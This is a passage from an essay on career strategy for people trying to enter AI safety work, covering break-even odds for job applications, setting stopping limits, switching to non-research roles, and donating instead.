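The amount of savings doesn't appear in the formula. The model assumes p never changes, so if the first month is worthwhile, the last one is too, and the person should continue until the money runs out. Real applicants learn from rejections and have reason to stop sooner. The post advises them to work out their break-even chance first, and to apply for a few jobs before leaving the one they have. It also suggests that anyone refused a career transition grant should stay in their job. A refusal does make the attempt more expensive, but it is only one noisy judgment of ability, and the funder may have been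 short of money.

The two kinds of advice mostly concern different costs. Suppose that in the stopping example a year without pay costs $60,000, which makes a post worth $360,000. Someone who takes an ordinary job and spends 63 hours a year on applications gives up time worth about $3,150, at $50 an hour. They break even if their chance of getting a post is 0.9%, so even an applicant who knew they were weak, with a 5% chance, could sensibly keep applying. After the second failure, the applicant in the example should take a paid job but can keep applying. This assumes that having a job doesn't hurt their chances much, and that they can bear the rejections, which some people find harder than the lost hours.

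A limit is easiest to set before the search begins, when the candidate has not yet invested time or money in it and has no recent rejection to react to. The limit could be 12 months without pay, or 20 applications without an interview. It helps to decide at the same time what would justify an extension, such as final interviews or a mentor's offer to fund more work. Otherwise almost any encouraging conversation can seem like a reason to continue.

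### Leaving research without leaving the cause

Someone who fails as a researcher has learned little about whether they would be good at operations, communications or policy. In the stopping example, a person with two research failures has a 15% chance of success in a third year. If their ability in another kind of work is unrelated to their research ability, and that work has the same starting odds, their chance there is still 22.5%. They might do better to change roles than to try research again or leave the field.

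These roles can be hard to get too. In *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, Marais (2026), a freelance web designer, describes treating paid work as a side project for six months while volunteering to redesign two AI safety organizations' websites. Advisers kept saying that the field needed such skills, but Marais still had no paid contract in it. In the comments, one person objects that a field with a real shortage wouldn't expect months of unpaid work, and another expects that some people give up after a year or two of trying. A hiring manager advises applicants to show that they have succeeded at the kind of work they want to do, rather than write publicly about AI safety.

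Changing roles can therefore prolong the wait for a paid job. A person who has spent two unpaid years on research and then starts a third in operations still goes another year without pay, even if the odds are better. Another commenter proposes short paid projects, which would let applicants and employers test the match without unpaid work.

People can also support the cause from an ordinary job. *Advice to pivot* points out that someone who would have spent $25,000 on a six-month attempt could donate that money to AI safety organizations instead. Unlike taking a job, donating doesn't displace another applicant.
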